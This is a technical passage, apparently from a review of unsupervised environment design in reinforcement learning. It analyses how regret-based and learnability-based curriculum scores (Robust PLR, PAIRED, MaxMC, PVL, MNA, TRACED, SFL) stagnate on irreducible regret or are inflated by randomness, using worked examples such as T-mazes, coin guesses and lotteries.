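In a second experiment, half of the generated mazes set the student's observations to zero. The best policy for any one of these mazes loses nothing, because it can make the right moves without seeing. The student has to search for the goal blind, so its regret stays high. Robust PLR again trained almost entirely on these levels, and ReMiDi again did better, but the Robust PLR students still solved many of the ordinary test mazes. Practice at finding a goal blind evidently carries over to some extent, unlike practice at guessing a turn in a T-maze. How much a student loses through stagnation therefore also depends on what it learns from the levels it keeps training on.

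Half of the levels in these experiments were of the troublesome kind, so they could easily fill a buffer. Rarer ones could still take up a lot of training, because Robust PLR ranks the buffer by regret. With the settings for the maze experiments, it draws roughly 190,000 new levels in a run. If 1 in 1,000 were a T-maze, it would find about 190, or 5% of its 4,000-level buffer. If those 190 ranked highest and each level's weight were proportional to 1 divided by its rank, they would get about two thirds of the weight assigned by regret.

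### Sixty-four levers

In the lever game, the student pulls one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On half of the levels, the student can see which lever is correct. The reward on these levels is +1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are +10 and −10. Beukman and colleagues multiplied the hidden rewards by 10 to imitate a harder problem that also has larger rewards.

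When the answer is hidden, a student that guesses at random averages

(1/64) × 10 − (63/64) × 10 ≈ −9.69

The best policy for that particular level always pulls the correct lever and gets 10. The same calculation when the answer is visible gives the second row of the table.

| Correct lever | Best return | Average from guessing | Regret from guessing | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
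| Hidden | 10 | −9.69 | 19.69 | 20 |
| Visible | 1 | −0.97 | 1.97 | 2 |

A student that ignores a visible answer and always pulls a wrong lever has a regret of 2. Even a perfectly trained student has about ten times that regret on levels where the answer is hidden, so a teacher that maximises regret never gains by showing the answer.

The factor of 10 makes the failure starker but isn't necessary for it. If the reward for hidden answers were also +1 or −1, guessing them would give a regret of 1.97. When the answer is visible and the student succeeds at rate s, its regret is 2(1 − s), which falls below 1.97 once s exceeds 1/64. The teacher could therefore ignore the visible levels once the student did slightly better than chance.

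In the experiment, both methods found the hidden lever about 1.5% of the time, the best that guessing can achieve. On levels where the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students were always correct, while Robust PLR's students failed because they had almost never trained on such levels. Both sets of students met the minimax regret standard, so checking only the largest regret would not have revealed this difference.

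### Simulated robots

The last experiment used the Brax physics simulator and four robot bodies, in episodes of 100 steps. On type A levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level multiplied its actions by fixed amounts. On type B levels, it had to guess whether one part of its action should be positive or negative. It received +10,000 for a correct guess and −10,000 for a wrong one, and the episode then ended. The robot could see the level's type, but not the correct answer on type B.

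The best return for walking has no exact formula, so Beukman and colleagues instead used the return of a policy they had trained to convergence without disturbances. They then measured how well each student walked without disturbances. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over 10 seeds.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
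| Lowest return | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
| ReMiDi | 257 ± 35 | 321 ± 16 | 193 ± 2 | 344 ± 21 |

Both alternatives trained mainly on type B. The differences are large for all four bodies, but so is the regret that random guessing leaves on type B, which is 10,000, or about 29 times the best walking score in the table. With a less extreme ratio, the teacher might have spent some time on walking before it switched to type B.

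None of these comparisons includes domain randomization. A student trained on random levels would have seen ordinary mazes, or visible levers, about half the time, and would not have stagnated in this way. The experiments show that ReMiDi repairs a regret-based teacher, but not that the repaired teacher is better than choosing levels at random.

### Does it happen outside these experiments?

Beukman and colleagues designed their environments to have a lot of irreducible regret, and write that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They explain that in many benchmarks a single policy can do well on every level, so there is little or no irreducible regret, and that most systems estimate regret imperfectly, so they may not rank the levels with high irreducible regret at the top. In PAIRED, for example, if the antagonist also guesses at the fork of a T-maze, it scores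 the same on average as the protagonist, so the estimated regret is zero in expectation when the true regret is 1. Beukman and colleagues expect stagnation to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex. Mead and colleagues, who work on better estimates, still frame the task as a minimax regret game.

More accurate regret does help when the student can see everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in their fully visible mouse-and-cheese mazes, where irreducible regret is zero. Levels that teach the right goal made up as little as 1 in 100,000 of the random draws. When ACCEL calculated regret from the exact best return, it performed well in all three of their environments at every nonzero proportion they tried. When it estimated the best return from past attempts, it did worse than domain randomization in the most complex of the three. Exact regret gave the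 best results in that study, but the same kind of information misled Robust PLR in the T-mazes because the student there couldn't observe what the best policy for each level relies on.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest a refinement similar to Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret to restore their own guarantee, which weakens when the student will be used on levels with less irreducible regret than the worst ones. The refinement would work for ordinary mazes and T-mazes, because the student can tell them apart, but it would not help with a 90/10 mix of T-mazes, where the loss comes from having the wrong odds for levels that look the same.

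Another approach is to stop the teacher from concentrating on a few levels in the first place. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, cite stagnation as one of several problems with regret, though their main concern is that earlier methods come with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. They add a bonus for spreading probability over many levels. If y is the teacher's distribution over levels and s is the list of scores, the teacher maximises

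Σ yᵢsᵢ + αH(y)

where H(y) is the entropy of the distribution, which is largest when all levels are equally likely, and α sets the size of the bonus. The best choice for the teacher makes each yᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/α). Take α = 0.1, with a regret of 1 for each T-maze. A T-maze is then about 2.7 times as likely as an ordinary maze that the student cannot solve at all. When the student solves that maze half the time, the ratio is about 245, and when it has mastered it, about 22,000. The student does get some practice on ordinary mazes, but the practice dries up long before it has mastered them.

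The theoretical version also sets a minimum probability for every level, which would keep the practice going at a low rate. But the implemented program keeps replacing low-scoring levels in its buffer with higher-scoring new ones, and a minimum probability does not help a maze that has been removed. Monette and colleagues prove that the theoretical version converges to a policy that small changes cannot improve, which is valuable where regret reflects what the student can still learn. When regret is irreducible and the bonus is small, more reliable convergence would make the student more likely to stagnate.

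They compared their method with domain randomization and two methods that select levels by score, but not with ReMiDi. Exact regret was available in only one of their three benchmarks, mazes with 60 walls. In those mazes, using regret as the score produced the most robust students on the hardest solvable levels. This fits the results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and the observation that standard mazes have little irreducible regret.

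Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, give stagnation as a reason to score levels by novelty as well as regret. Their program fits a statistical model to the states and actions in the student's recent training, then scores a new level by the average of −log p(state, action), which is higher when the level's states and actions are less probable under the model. After thousands of T-mazes, another T-maze would score low, and an ordinary maze, which the stagnating student needs, would score high. Teoh and colleagues report better results on unfamiliar levels when they add this score to Robust PLR and ACCEL on three benchmarks. However, if those benchmarks resemble earlier ones in having little irreducible regret, the gains are weak evidence that the score helps with stagnation.

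Novelty can also mislead a teacher when the environment is noisy. Even if the model learns the exact distribution of states and actions, their average novelty score equals the entropy of that distribution. A level full of random flicker would therefore keep a higher score than a quieter level the model knows equally well, no matter how often the student had seen it.

Other corrections change how the student learns from levels without changing which levels the teacher chooses. Stagnation limits these too. Beukman and colleagues object to one such method, SAMPLR, because correcting the odds among the levels a teacher presents does nothing for levels the teacher never presents.

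## How noise inflates estimated regret

To estimate regret, a teacher must approximate both the best possible return and the student's average return. When outcomes depend partly on chance, both approximations vary from one episode to the next. The usual formulas take a maximum or discard negative values, so the errors don't cancel out and noise raises the estimate on average.

### PAIRED's estimate

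When PAIRED compares its two students over several episodes, Dennis and colleagues use the antagonist's highest return but the protagonist's mean return. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) writes this out for M episodes each, with Rᴬ for the antagonist's returns and Rᴾ for the protagonist's:

Regret ≈ maxᵢ Rᵢᴬ − (1/M) Σ Rₘᴾ

Dennis and colleagues report that using the antagonist's best episode instead of its average made the generator's reward less noisy and more accurate for difficult but solvable levels. The maximum makes sense on a deterministic level, where no episode can earn more than the best policy would, and the antagonist's best episode is usually closer to that limit than its average. But on a level with random outcomes, a lucky episode can earn more than any policy earns on average.

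Take the coin guess in which the simulator tosses the coin after the guess. Both agents average 0.5 and the true regret is 0. The antagonist's highest return is 1 unless it loses all M guesses, so the expected estimate is

(1 − 0.5ᴹ) − 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.5ᴹ

The expected estimate is 0 for one episode, 0.25 for two, 0.44 for four and almost 0.5 for ten, so playing more episodes makes it worse. PAIRED's expected estimate never exceeds the true regret when it is calculated as a difference between averages, but with this version it can exceed the true regret on a random level.

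Dennis and colleagues also tried a population of agents that each play once, and estimated regret as the highest return minus the mean return. With two agents, this is half the absolute difference between their returns, so it is never negative, and any difference due to luck counts as regret. The population versions did worse than the original in the mazes, which Dennis and colleagues attribute to the loss of coordination between the antagonist and the generator. They did suspect noise in another experiment, where they trained the two students on regret instead of the ordinary reward. The students learned less complex behaviour, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that the regret was "very noisy" because it depended on the other agent's varying performance.

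Comparing averages avoids the inflation caused by the maximum. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) does this in the related problem of training a learning algorithm. The teacher's score is the expected return of an agent trained with a standard algorithm minus that of an agent trained with the algorithm being trained. The effect of luck shrinks as the number of test episodes grows, but the method requires training a second agent. On Min-Atar, a set of simplified Atari games, this score led to better generalisation than two scores based on prediction errors.

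### Scores based on prediction errors

Robust PLR's estimates rely on the student's value function. A temporal-difference error δ compares predictions only one step apart. Most programs therefore combine the errors from the rest of the episode by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE):

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, A_t is the single error δ_t. At λ = 1, it is the student's actual return from step t onwards minus the return the network predicted. A positive A_t therefore means the rest of the episode went better than predicted.

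The original Prioritized Level Replay scored a level by its *absolute value loss*, the average size of these errors over the latest episode of T steps:

(1/T) Σ |A_t|

Jiang and colleagues write that this may help the value network learn quickly, but can bias training in the long run towards policies with high variance. They also point out that it does not generally correspond to regret. One of the replacements they propose is *positive value loss* (PVL), which counts only the positive errors:

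(1/T) Σ max(A_t, 0)

An episode that goes better than predicted suggests that the student can do better than it usually does, and the size of the difference suggests by how much. Jiang and colleagues call this estimate highly biased because the predictions depend on the student's current policy, which may be far from the best one. Mead and colleagues add that PVL is highest where the student does better than expected, which seems the opposite of what is needed to find hard levels.

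Suppose the value function is exactly right for the current policy. The errors then average zero on every level, however much the student still has to learn there. Once the program discards the negative errors, the score depends only on how widely they vary. For an error X with a Gaussian distribution, mean zero and standard deviation σ,

E[max(X, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

The absolute value loss is twice as large, about 0.80σ. More episodes make the 0.40σ estimate more precise but don't lower it, because the program discards the negative errors before it averages. Averaging first would remove the noise, but it would also reduce the scores of all the other levels to zero.

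The errors can vary because the student sometimes chooses one action and sometimes another, with different results. PVL is then a useful sign that one of the actions is better. The errors can also vary because the same action leads to different results. PVL includes both kinds of variation, but only the first shows that the student has something to learn.

The timing of a random event also affects a level's PVL. Suppose a level has 20 steps and includes one fair coin toss worth 1 point, with no discounting and λ = 0.95. If the toss comes at the last step, GAE spreads the error back over the earlier steps, and the expected PVL is about 0.16. If it comes at the first step and the student sees the result at once, the expected PVL is only 0.0125. The true regret is 0 in both cases, but the later toss gives a score about 13 times higher.

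### The best return so far

Jiang and colleagues' other proposal, *maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC), uses the highest return that the student has ever achieved on the level, R_max:

(1/T) Σ (R_max − V(s_t))

The substitute for the best return no longer depends on the current policy, which removes some of the bias in PVL. In the driving task, where rewards arrive throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues subtracted only the initial value prediction, V(s₀).

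On a deterministic level, R_max rises towards the best possible return and cannot exceed it. As the student learns to repeat its best result, the predictions rise too and the score falls to zero. On a random level, R_max may come from an episode that no policy could repeat reliably, and R_max stays at least that high afterwards.

Estimated regret can also keep rising as a level is replayed. Suppose the returns on a level have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ whatever the student does, so the true regret is zero. The highest return so far is expected to be about 1.5σ above the mean after 10 episodes, 2.5σ after 100 and 3.2σ after 1,000. A high estimate leads to more replays, which raise the expected highest return and therefore the estimate.

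### Three levels with one decision

Each level below has one decision and a reward of 0 or 1. The value function correctly predicts the student's average return, and the student has won at least once. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

| Level | True regret | Absolute value loss | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tossed after the guess | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
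| Deterministic, solved 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Lottery that pays 10% of the time, whatever the student does | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

In the coin level, the prediction is 0.5. The student wins half the time, and when it wins, it beats the prediction by 0.5, so the PVL is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the other two levels, the prediction is 0.1 and the student beats it by 0.9 in one episode out of ten, so the PVL is 0.09.

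The student could gain 0.9 on the deterministic level and nothing on the lottery, but the two levels' scores differ only in the true regret column. The student's win rate, prediction and record are the same on both, so a formula that uses only those quantities gives both the same score.

PVL also ranks the coin above the deterministic level. If the student wins a level with probability p, the PVL is p(1 − p), the same as the learnability score. Its maximum is 0.25, which is the fair coin's score, so no deterministic level with these rewards can outrank the coin at any stage of training. MaxMC is 1 − p, so levels with rarer wins score higher. A lottery that the student wins 1% of the time scores 0.99, while a deterministic level that the student solves 10% of the time scores 0.9.

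As training raises the student's success rate on the deterministic level from 10% to 50% and then 100%, the level's PVL goes from 0.09 to 0.25 to 0, and its MaxMC falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0. The lottery's scores stay the same. Once the student has mastered every deterministic level, only coins and lotteries would still have positive scores.

MaxMC's estimate of 0.5 for the coin game would be the correct average regret if θ fixed the result before the guess. Its estimate of 0.9 for the lottery would be wrong even if θ fixed whether the lottery pays, because no action changes the result.

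A program could tell the last two levels apart by repeating the winning action, which would win every time on the deterministic level but only 10% of the time in the lottery. If the program replaced the record in MaxMC with the average return from the repeated action, it would correctly score the coin 0, the deterministic level 0.9 and the lottery 0. This is harder in longer levels because a fixed list of actions may no longer suit the situation after a random event. The program would have to repeat a whole policy instead, and would need to find a good one first.

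Scores also depend on the size of the rewards, so a random level with small rewards can rank below a deterministic one. For example, guessing a coin flip for a reward of 0.2 has a PVL of 0.05 and a MaxMC of 0.1. In experiments on icy roads, Robust PLR chose levels with less ice.

### Lucky scores in the buffer

The figures in the table are averages over many episodes, but a teacher may have only one episode to judge a new level by. After a win, a single guess at the coin gives a PVL of 0.5 and a single lottery gives 0.9. After a loss, both give 0.

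Suppose the teacher draws 1,000 coin levels and 1,000 lotteries that pay 10% of the time, and plays each once. About 500 coin levels will score 0.5 and about 100 lotteries will score 0.9. If the buffer holds 50 levels, it will contain only lotteries, although the coin levels have a higher PVL on average. Ranking single episodes by PVL therefore favours rare prizes even more than the formula implies.

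This selection effect also occurs when the errors in the scores average zero. Suppose all levels have the same true score and each measurement has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The top 2% of measurements will then be about 2.4σ too high on average. In the maze experiments by Beukman and colleagues, Robust PLR's buffer could hold about 2% of the randomly drawn levels.

The selected levels also tend to have the noisiest scores. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1 for half the levels and 0.3 for the other half, a teacher that keeps the top 2% will take nearly all of them from the noisier half.

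Comparing the average returns of two students does not avoid this problem. If both play the coin game ten times, the difference between their averages has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.22. Among many such levels, the top 2% will have an average estimated regret of about 0.5.

Robust PLR rescores a level after each replay, so a lucky score usually falls the next time the student plays. By then, the student has spent a training episode on the level. A useful level that gets a low score by bad luck may never enter the buffer, and the teacher would have to draw it again to correct the score. Playing each new level n times before scoring it divides the standard deviation of the average by √n. This reduces the selection effect, but it leaves the 0.40σ inflation in PVL and makes it more likely that the maximum return used by MaxMC is a lucky one.

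### The scores in robot navigation

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PVL and MaxMC pick out levels that a student can still learn from. The experiments used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot steers towards a goal using distance readings from a laser scanner. It knows the direction of the goal but can't see the whole map. The robot gets a reward of 4 for reaching the goal and −4 for a collision, with small rewards and penalties along the way.

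They took the best student from several runs of PLR with MaxMC and tested it on random levels. From these they chose 2,500, evenly divided into ten bands by the student's success rate, from 0 to 1. They then ran the student again with ten parallel copies of the simulator and compared the average score for each level with the student's success rate on it.

If only success matters, regret on a solvable level is 1 − p, where p is the student's success rate, so a good estimate of regret should have a strong negative correlation with p. The correlation was instead positive, at 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL, so both scores tended to be higher on levels the student already solved more often. MaxMC had no correlation with the learnability score. PVL had a weak one, but its scores varied so much that many mastered levels ranked alongside the useful ones.

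Mastered levels are common late in training, so this mistake is serious. In a test of about 10,000 random solvable levels, students trained with domain randomization and students trained with Rutherford and colleagues' method both solved 9,355 of them more than 90% of the time. In a multi-robot version of JaxNav, the latest regret-based methods did no better than domain randomization.

This pattern differs from the one in the table of one-decision levels. With a correct value function, MaxMC would fall as the success rate rose, while PVL would be highest at middle success rates and have no overall correlation with success rate across evenly filled bands. Rutherford and colleagues hypothesize that the main cause was poor value estimates, because the robot sees too little to predict its return accurately.

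Suppose the network can't tell easy levels from hard ones and predicts a return of 0.5 for all of them. With one decision and a reward of 0 or 1, a level that the student solves with probability p has a PVL of 0.5p. The PVL is 0.45 for a level that the student solves 90% of the time and 0.05 for one that it solves 10% of the time, even though the second level has higher regret.

A better network would not necessarily correct this. Suppose a student always turns left in T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. From what the student can see before the fork, the best possible prediction of its return is 0, the average of +1 and −1. In the left-goal maze, the student gets 1, so the PVL is 1 although regret is 0. In the right-goal maze, it gets −1, so the PVL is 0 although regret is 2. MaxMC also wrongly ranks the left-goal maze higher, scoring it 1 and the right-goal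 maze −1.

Rutherford and colleagues also trained students with a "perfect regret" score of 1 − p on levels they had checked were solvable. This score was the only alternative that matched their learnability method on both each student's worst levels and a set of hand-designed levels. The result supports their conclusion that errors in estimating regret hold back regret-based methods. Without the check, the score did poorly because it gave impossible levels the maximum score of 1.

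This kind of solvability check would not be enough on random levels. A lottery that the student wins 10% of the time counts as solvable, but 1 − p gives it an estimated regret of 0.9. The correct regret is p\* − p, where p\* is the best success rate any policy can achieve. On solvable deterministic levels p\* is 1, so Rutherford and colleagues could use 1 − p.

According to the study, all its environments are deterministic. Its results therefore show that estimated regret can fail without any randomness in the environment, probably because of what the student can't see. The study does not measure how much worse random events would make the estimates.

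### Newer estimates

Later work tries to improve on PVL and MaxMC. *PACE* (2026) points out that scores based on GAE inherit errors from the value function, while those based on actual returns have high variance and need a lot of computation. It adds that comparing returns from two versions of the student, as some methods do to measure progress, increases the variance further. Its title refers to parameter change, meaning how training changes the student's network. Random rewards can also cause such changes. When the student guesses a coin toss, a standard learning rule makes that guess more likely if it was right and less likely if it was wrong. A score based on the size of individual changes would count both, but in a score based on the net change over many episodes, they would largely cancel.

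Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, argue that PVL misses an important part of regret. They split the regret of one action into the error in the value estimate, the difference in immediate reward and the difference in future value. The last part depends on how well a model predicts where an action will lead. They therefore train a second network to predict the next state and add its average prediction error, ATPL (average transition-prediction loss), to the score:

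Estimated regret = PVL + α × ATPL

The setting α determines the weight of the prediction error. On a deterministic level, the network makes errors because it has not yet learned how something works, and practice will reduce them. If an action leads at random to one of two states, no single prediction can be right every time, however much the network practices. If the two states are equally likely and coded as 0 and 1, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.5, and the average squared error stays at 0.25.

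Random transitions would therefore raise this score on top of any increase in PVL, even when they have no effect on the reward. A lamp that flickers unpredictably in a corner of the maze leaves the true regret and the PVL unchanged, but the level will always have a positive ATPL if the lamp is part of the state that the network predicts. The novelty score of Teoh and colleagues has the same weakness to flicker. Cho and colleagues prove that the prediction error is an upper bound on the part of the future-value difference that comes from model errors. An upper bound can be large when the quantity it bounds is zero, so the proof doesn't rule out inflated scores.

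TRACED also rewards a level if the estimated regret of other levels falls after the student trains on it. If a coin level scores 0.5 after a lucky guess and 0 at the next attempt, TRACED can wrongly credit that drop to whatever level the student trained on in between. Cho and colleagues convert the combined scores to ranks so that one extreme value can't dominate, but a lucky score can still reach the top of the ranking.

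The TRACED paper tests its method mainly on mazes and on a simulated two-legged robot that walks over varied terrain. In the mazes, TRACED solved 22% more of the unseen test levels than ACCEL after the same 10,000 training updates, using 6% more computing time. This is good evidence that prediction error helps when there are dynamics left to learn. The tests were not designed to isolate the effect of random transitions, so the expected inflation is inferred from the formula.

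Mead and colleagues take a different approach with *Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA), which measures how far the student falls short of good prospects that it had during the episode. Let Jₙ be the rewards from the next n steps plus the predicted value of the state after them:

Jₙ = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n−1} + γⁿV(s_{t+n})

J₀ is simply V(s_t). The n-step estimate is

Gₙ = max(J₀, J₁, …, Jₙ) − Jₙ

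If the predicted return rises to 0.8 at a junction and then falls to 0.3 after a wrong turn, the shortfall is 0.5, assuming no discounting or intermediate rewards. The program combines the estimates for different n with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ and averages them over the episode. It sets the score to zero if the student has never solved the level, because an overoptimistic value function could otherwise give an impossible level a high score.

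The argument for MNA assumes a deterministic environment, as Mead and colleagues state. If the student has reached a state worth 0.8, the best policy can reach it again by taking the same actions, so its return must be at least 0.8. In a random environment, the student may have reached the state by luck, or may have lost its good position without making a mistake.

The formula gives a positive score to the coin tossed after the guess. The prediction is 0.5, so the shortfall is zero after a win and 0.5 after a loss, which averages 0.25. The weights multiply this average by λ because the estimate for n = 0 is always zero. At λ = 0.95, MNA is therefore about 0.24, although the true regret is 0. By the same arithmetic, a deterministic level that the student solves 10% of the time and a lottery that pays 10% of the time both score 0.09λ. The lottery passes the check for unsolved levels after a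 single win.

These averages are the PVL figures multiplied by λ. When the value function is correct, good and bad surprises balance, so counting the bad ones instead of the good ones makes little difference to the average in levels with one decision. Scores for single episodes do differ, because PVL is highest when the student has just won a rare prize and MNA is highest when it has just had a rare loss. Under MNA, a lottery that pays 90% of the time would score 0.9λ after a loss.

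Mead and colleagues tested MNA on ordinary mazes and on mazes where a locked door may block the way to the goal, so that the student has to find a key first. On the locked-door mazes, PLR did extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC, but with MNA it was the best of the existing methods. That is a large improvement on levels that are hard because the student has yet to learn a skill, but neither kind of maze had random transitions.

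They also used MNA to train a generator that builds each level while the student explores it. The generator adds only what the student is about to see, and its reward for each part is the estimated regret from the student's next steps. This makes it easier for the generator to learn which features produce a high score. If it could place doors that open at random, it could learn to add more of them, whereas Robust PLR finds such doors only when they appear in its random draws. Mead and colleagues did not include random doors in their main experiments, so how strongly a generator would favour them is unknown.

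## Success-rate variance mixes skill with luck

Regret estimates were so unreliable in the robot navigation tests that Rutherford and colleagues proposed a different score. They measure the student's success rate p on each level and give the level a *learnability score* of p(1 − p). The score is 0 when the student always or never solves the level, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 0.25, the maximum, when it succeeds half the time.

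They argue mainly that the score, p(1 − p), is an expected improvement, because p is the chance that the student has a success to learn from and 1 − p is the most it can still gain. They also cite Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed for two simple models of learning that picking the level with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at each step. Finally, p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the student is.

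### Sampling for Learnability

The algorithm built on this score, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), is simpler than Robust PLR. With the default settings, it repeats these steps:

1. The program draws 5,000 random levels and has the student play them without learning.
2. It calculates p(1 − p) for each level and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores.
3. For the next 50 updates, the student trains on batches of 256 levels, half from those 1,000 and half newly drawn at random.

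Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL on four benchmarks: JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with several, ordinary mazes, and a set of grid-world puzzles with changing rules (without ACCEL on the puzzles). They drew about 10,000 random solvable levels and picked the small share on which each trained student did worst. They then had the student replay those levels and reported only the second result, so bad luck in the first round could not make a student look worse than it was. SFL did best on these worst levels in all four benchmarks. With one robot, the methods were about equal on average over all levels, so the gain was in robustness. The extra play in step 1 takes time, so in two of the benchmarks SFL made fewer learning updates to keep the comparison fair.

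### The coin guess gets the top score

The learnability score equals PVL on levels with one decision, a reward of 0 or 1 and a correct value function. Wins come with probability p and beat the prediction by 1 − p, and PVL counts losses as 0:

PVL = p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 = p(1 − p)

In a longer level with the reward at the end, PVL is usually lower than p(1 − p), because the prediction improves once the student can see how the episode is going.

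If the network instead predicts v, the PVL of the one-decision level is p(1 − v). SFL removes the error in v by counting wins, which probably explains much of its advantage in JaxNav, where the value estimates were poor. But it still measures the same variation. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, saw the two scores diverge in Kinetix, a simulator of varied physics tasks. In its most complex setting, PLR kept giving high priority to levels with high PVL, although their learnability and success rates were low. The ranking of predicted returns also matched the ranking of actual returns worst in that setting, as one would expect if bad predictions caused the divergence. They describe learnability as a proxy for being near the student's learning frontier, not a direct measure of future improvement.

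A coin-guessing task keeps the highest possible learnability, 0.25, however long the student trains. Rare prizes do less harm here than under MaxMC, because a lottery that is won 1% of the time has a learnability of only about 0.01.

Suppose 5% of the random levels are coin guesses and the program measures success rates accurately. A batch of 5,000 then contains 250 coin guesses, and all of them will be among the 1,000 levels the program keeps. They make up a quarter of the buffer and 15% of the training levels. If 20% of the random levels are coin guesses, they can fill the whole buffer and make up 60% of the training levels. That share can't go much higher unless coin guesses are very common, because half of the training levels are always random. Robust PLR has no such limit, since it trains only on selected levels.

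The product argument fails for the coin because the room for improvement is the true regret, p\* − p, where p\* is the best possible success rate. With that correction, the product becomes

p(p\* − p)

For the coin, this score is 0.5 × 0 = 0, as it should be. But a teacher would need to know p\* for each level to use it, and SFL was meant to work without p\*. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their method to "deterministic, binary outcome domains".

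*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses the score outside that restriction. A language model writes levels for Craftax, a survival game, as short programs. Each program produces a new layout in every episode, so p is an average over random layouts. The method uses learnability to decide which levels to replay and which to develop further, and the students' average return was 17% higher than with the best alternative. Random layouts don't necessarily make the score misleading. If a student always solves half the layouts and always fails the other half, p is 0.5, and the student may well be able to learn the layouts it fails.

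A level that chance limits to a 50% success rate would be a problem for this system, though. The program only develops a level further if its success rate is at least 50%, and among those levels it favours high learnability. The limited level would therefore have the highest possible weight, and would keep it as long as the student rarely solved any of the levels derived from it. A fifth of the training always takes place in the original game, which gives the system some protection.

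### Scores for any size of return

To use learnability in games with more than two outcomes, Monette and colleagues started from the variance reading, as Rutherford and colleagues had suggested. The natural extension is the spread of returns when the student plays the same level several times. They found that this wasn't enough, because in several environments the spread was also high on levels where the student did very badly. They therefore multiply it by a factor that is largest for levels of average difficulty:

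Score = σ_level × N(μ_level | μ, σ²)

Here μ_level and σ_level are the mean and standard deviation of the student's returns on the level, and N is the height of a bell curve fitted to the mean returns of all levels in the buffer. On Craftax, both SFL with this score and the paper's own method did better than PLR with MaxMC, the strongest earlier curriculum method on that benchmark.

Monette and colleagues describe the score as a generalisation to deterministic settings, and an example shows why that restriction remains. Suppose the returns on a level have a standard deviation of 1, and the designer adds a fair coin toss at the end, worth +3 or −3. The mean return stays the same, so the bell-curve factor hardly changes. The standard deviation rises to √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, and the score more than triples, although the student has nothing more to learn.

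### Choices, chance and the two together

The obvious next step is to split the variance into a part that comes from the student and a part that comes from the environment. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, do this for card games and similar contests with the *law of total variance*. Let Y be the outcome and A the player's choices, with one choice fixed in advance for every situation that might come up. Then

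Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A]) + E[Var(Y | A)]

The first term measures how much the average outcome varies with the player's choices. The second measures the variation that remains when those choices are fixed. Replacing A with the chance events in the same formula gives the variation in the average outcome due to chance alone. The separate contributions of choice and chance need not add up to the total, because the effect of a choice can depend on which chance event occurs. The remainder is the *interaction*.

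The table applies this to levels with one decision and a reward of 0 or 1.

| Level and student | Total variance | Choices alone | Chance alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, solved 10% of the time | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery that pays 10% of the time | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Coin guess, student always picks heads | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin guess, student picks at random | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
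| T-maze with the goal on the left, student turns at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The split separates the deterministic level from the lottery, which p(1 − p) cannot do. Subtracting the effect of chance alone would not be enough, however. When the student guesses a coin flip at random, neither the guess nor the coin alone changes the average outcome, so all the variance is interaction. Cloud and Laber make the same point with a game of rock-paper-scissors against a random opponent. They also analysed 150,000 hands of poker against the program DeepStack, and estimated that the cards alone explained between 0 and 2% of the variance in profit per hand for most players. They attribute the rest mostly to the players' own random choices and to the interaction between choices and cards, so 2% would greatly underestimate the luck in a hand.

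Scoring levels by the variance from choices alone would still mislead a teacher, as the last row of the table shows. The goal's position is a fixed part of the level, so the student's turn fully decides the outcome and all the variance is attributed to its choices. Yet the student can't see which of the two T-mazes it is in, and practice on an even mix of them can't help it. Rock-paper-scissors likewise has no chance events, because the players' choices fully decide the outcome, although most people would call it a game of luck.

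The T-maze problem goes away if the program calculates the variance over all the levels that look the same to the student. In an even mix, turning left and turning right both succeed half the time, so the variance from choices is 0. In a 90/10 mix, turning left succeeds 90% of the time and turning right 10%, so for a student that turns at random, the variance from choices is 0.4², or 0.16. It should be positive here, since the student should learn to turn left. But to calculate it, the designer has to know which levels look the same and how common each one is.

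The variance from a student's own choices can also understate how much the student could improve. A student that always turned right in the 90/10 mix would have no such variance, although it could raise its success rate from 10% to 90%. This variance reflects only differences in value among the choices the student currently makes, so it misses better choices that the student never makes.

Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, carry out a similar split for each step of a single episode. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the student's average action in that situation, and they count this as skill. Luck is how much better the next state turned out than the average state that the action leads to:

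Luck = V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s′) | s_t, a_t]

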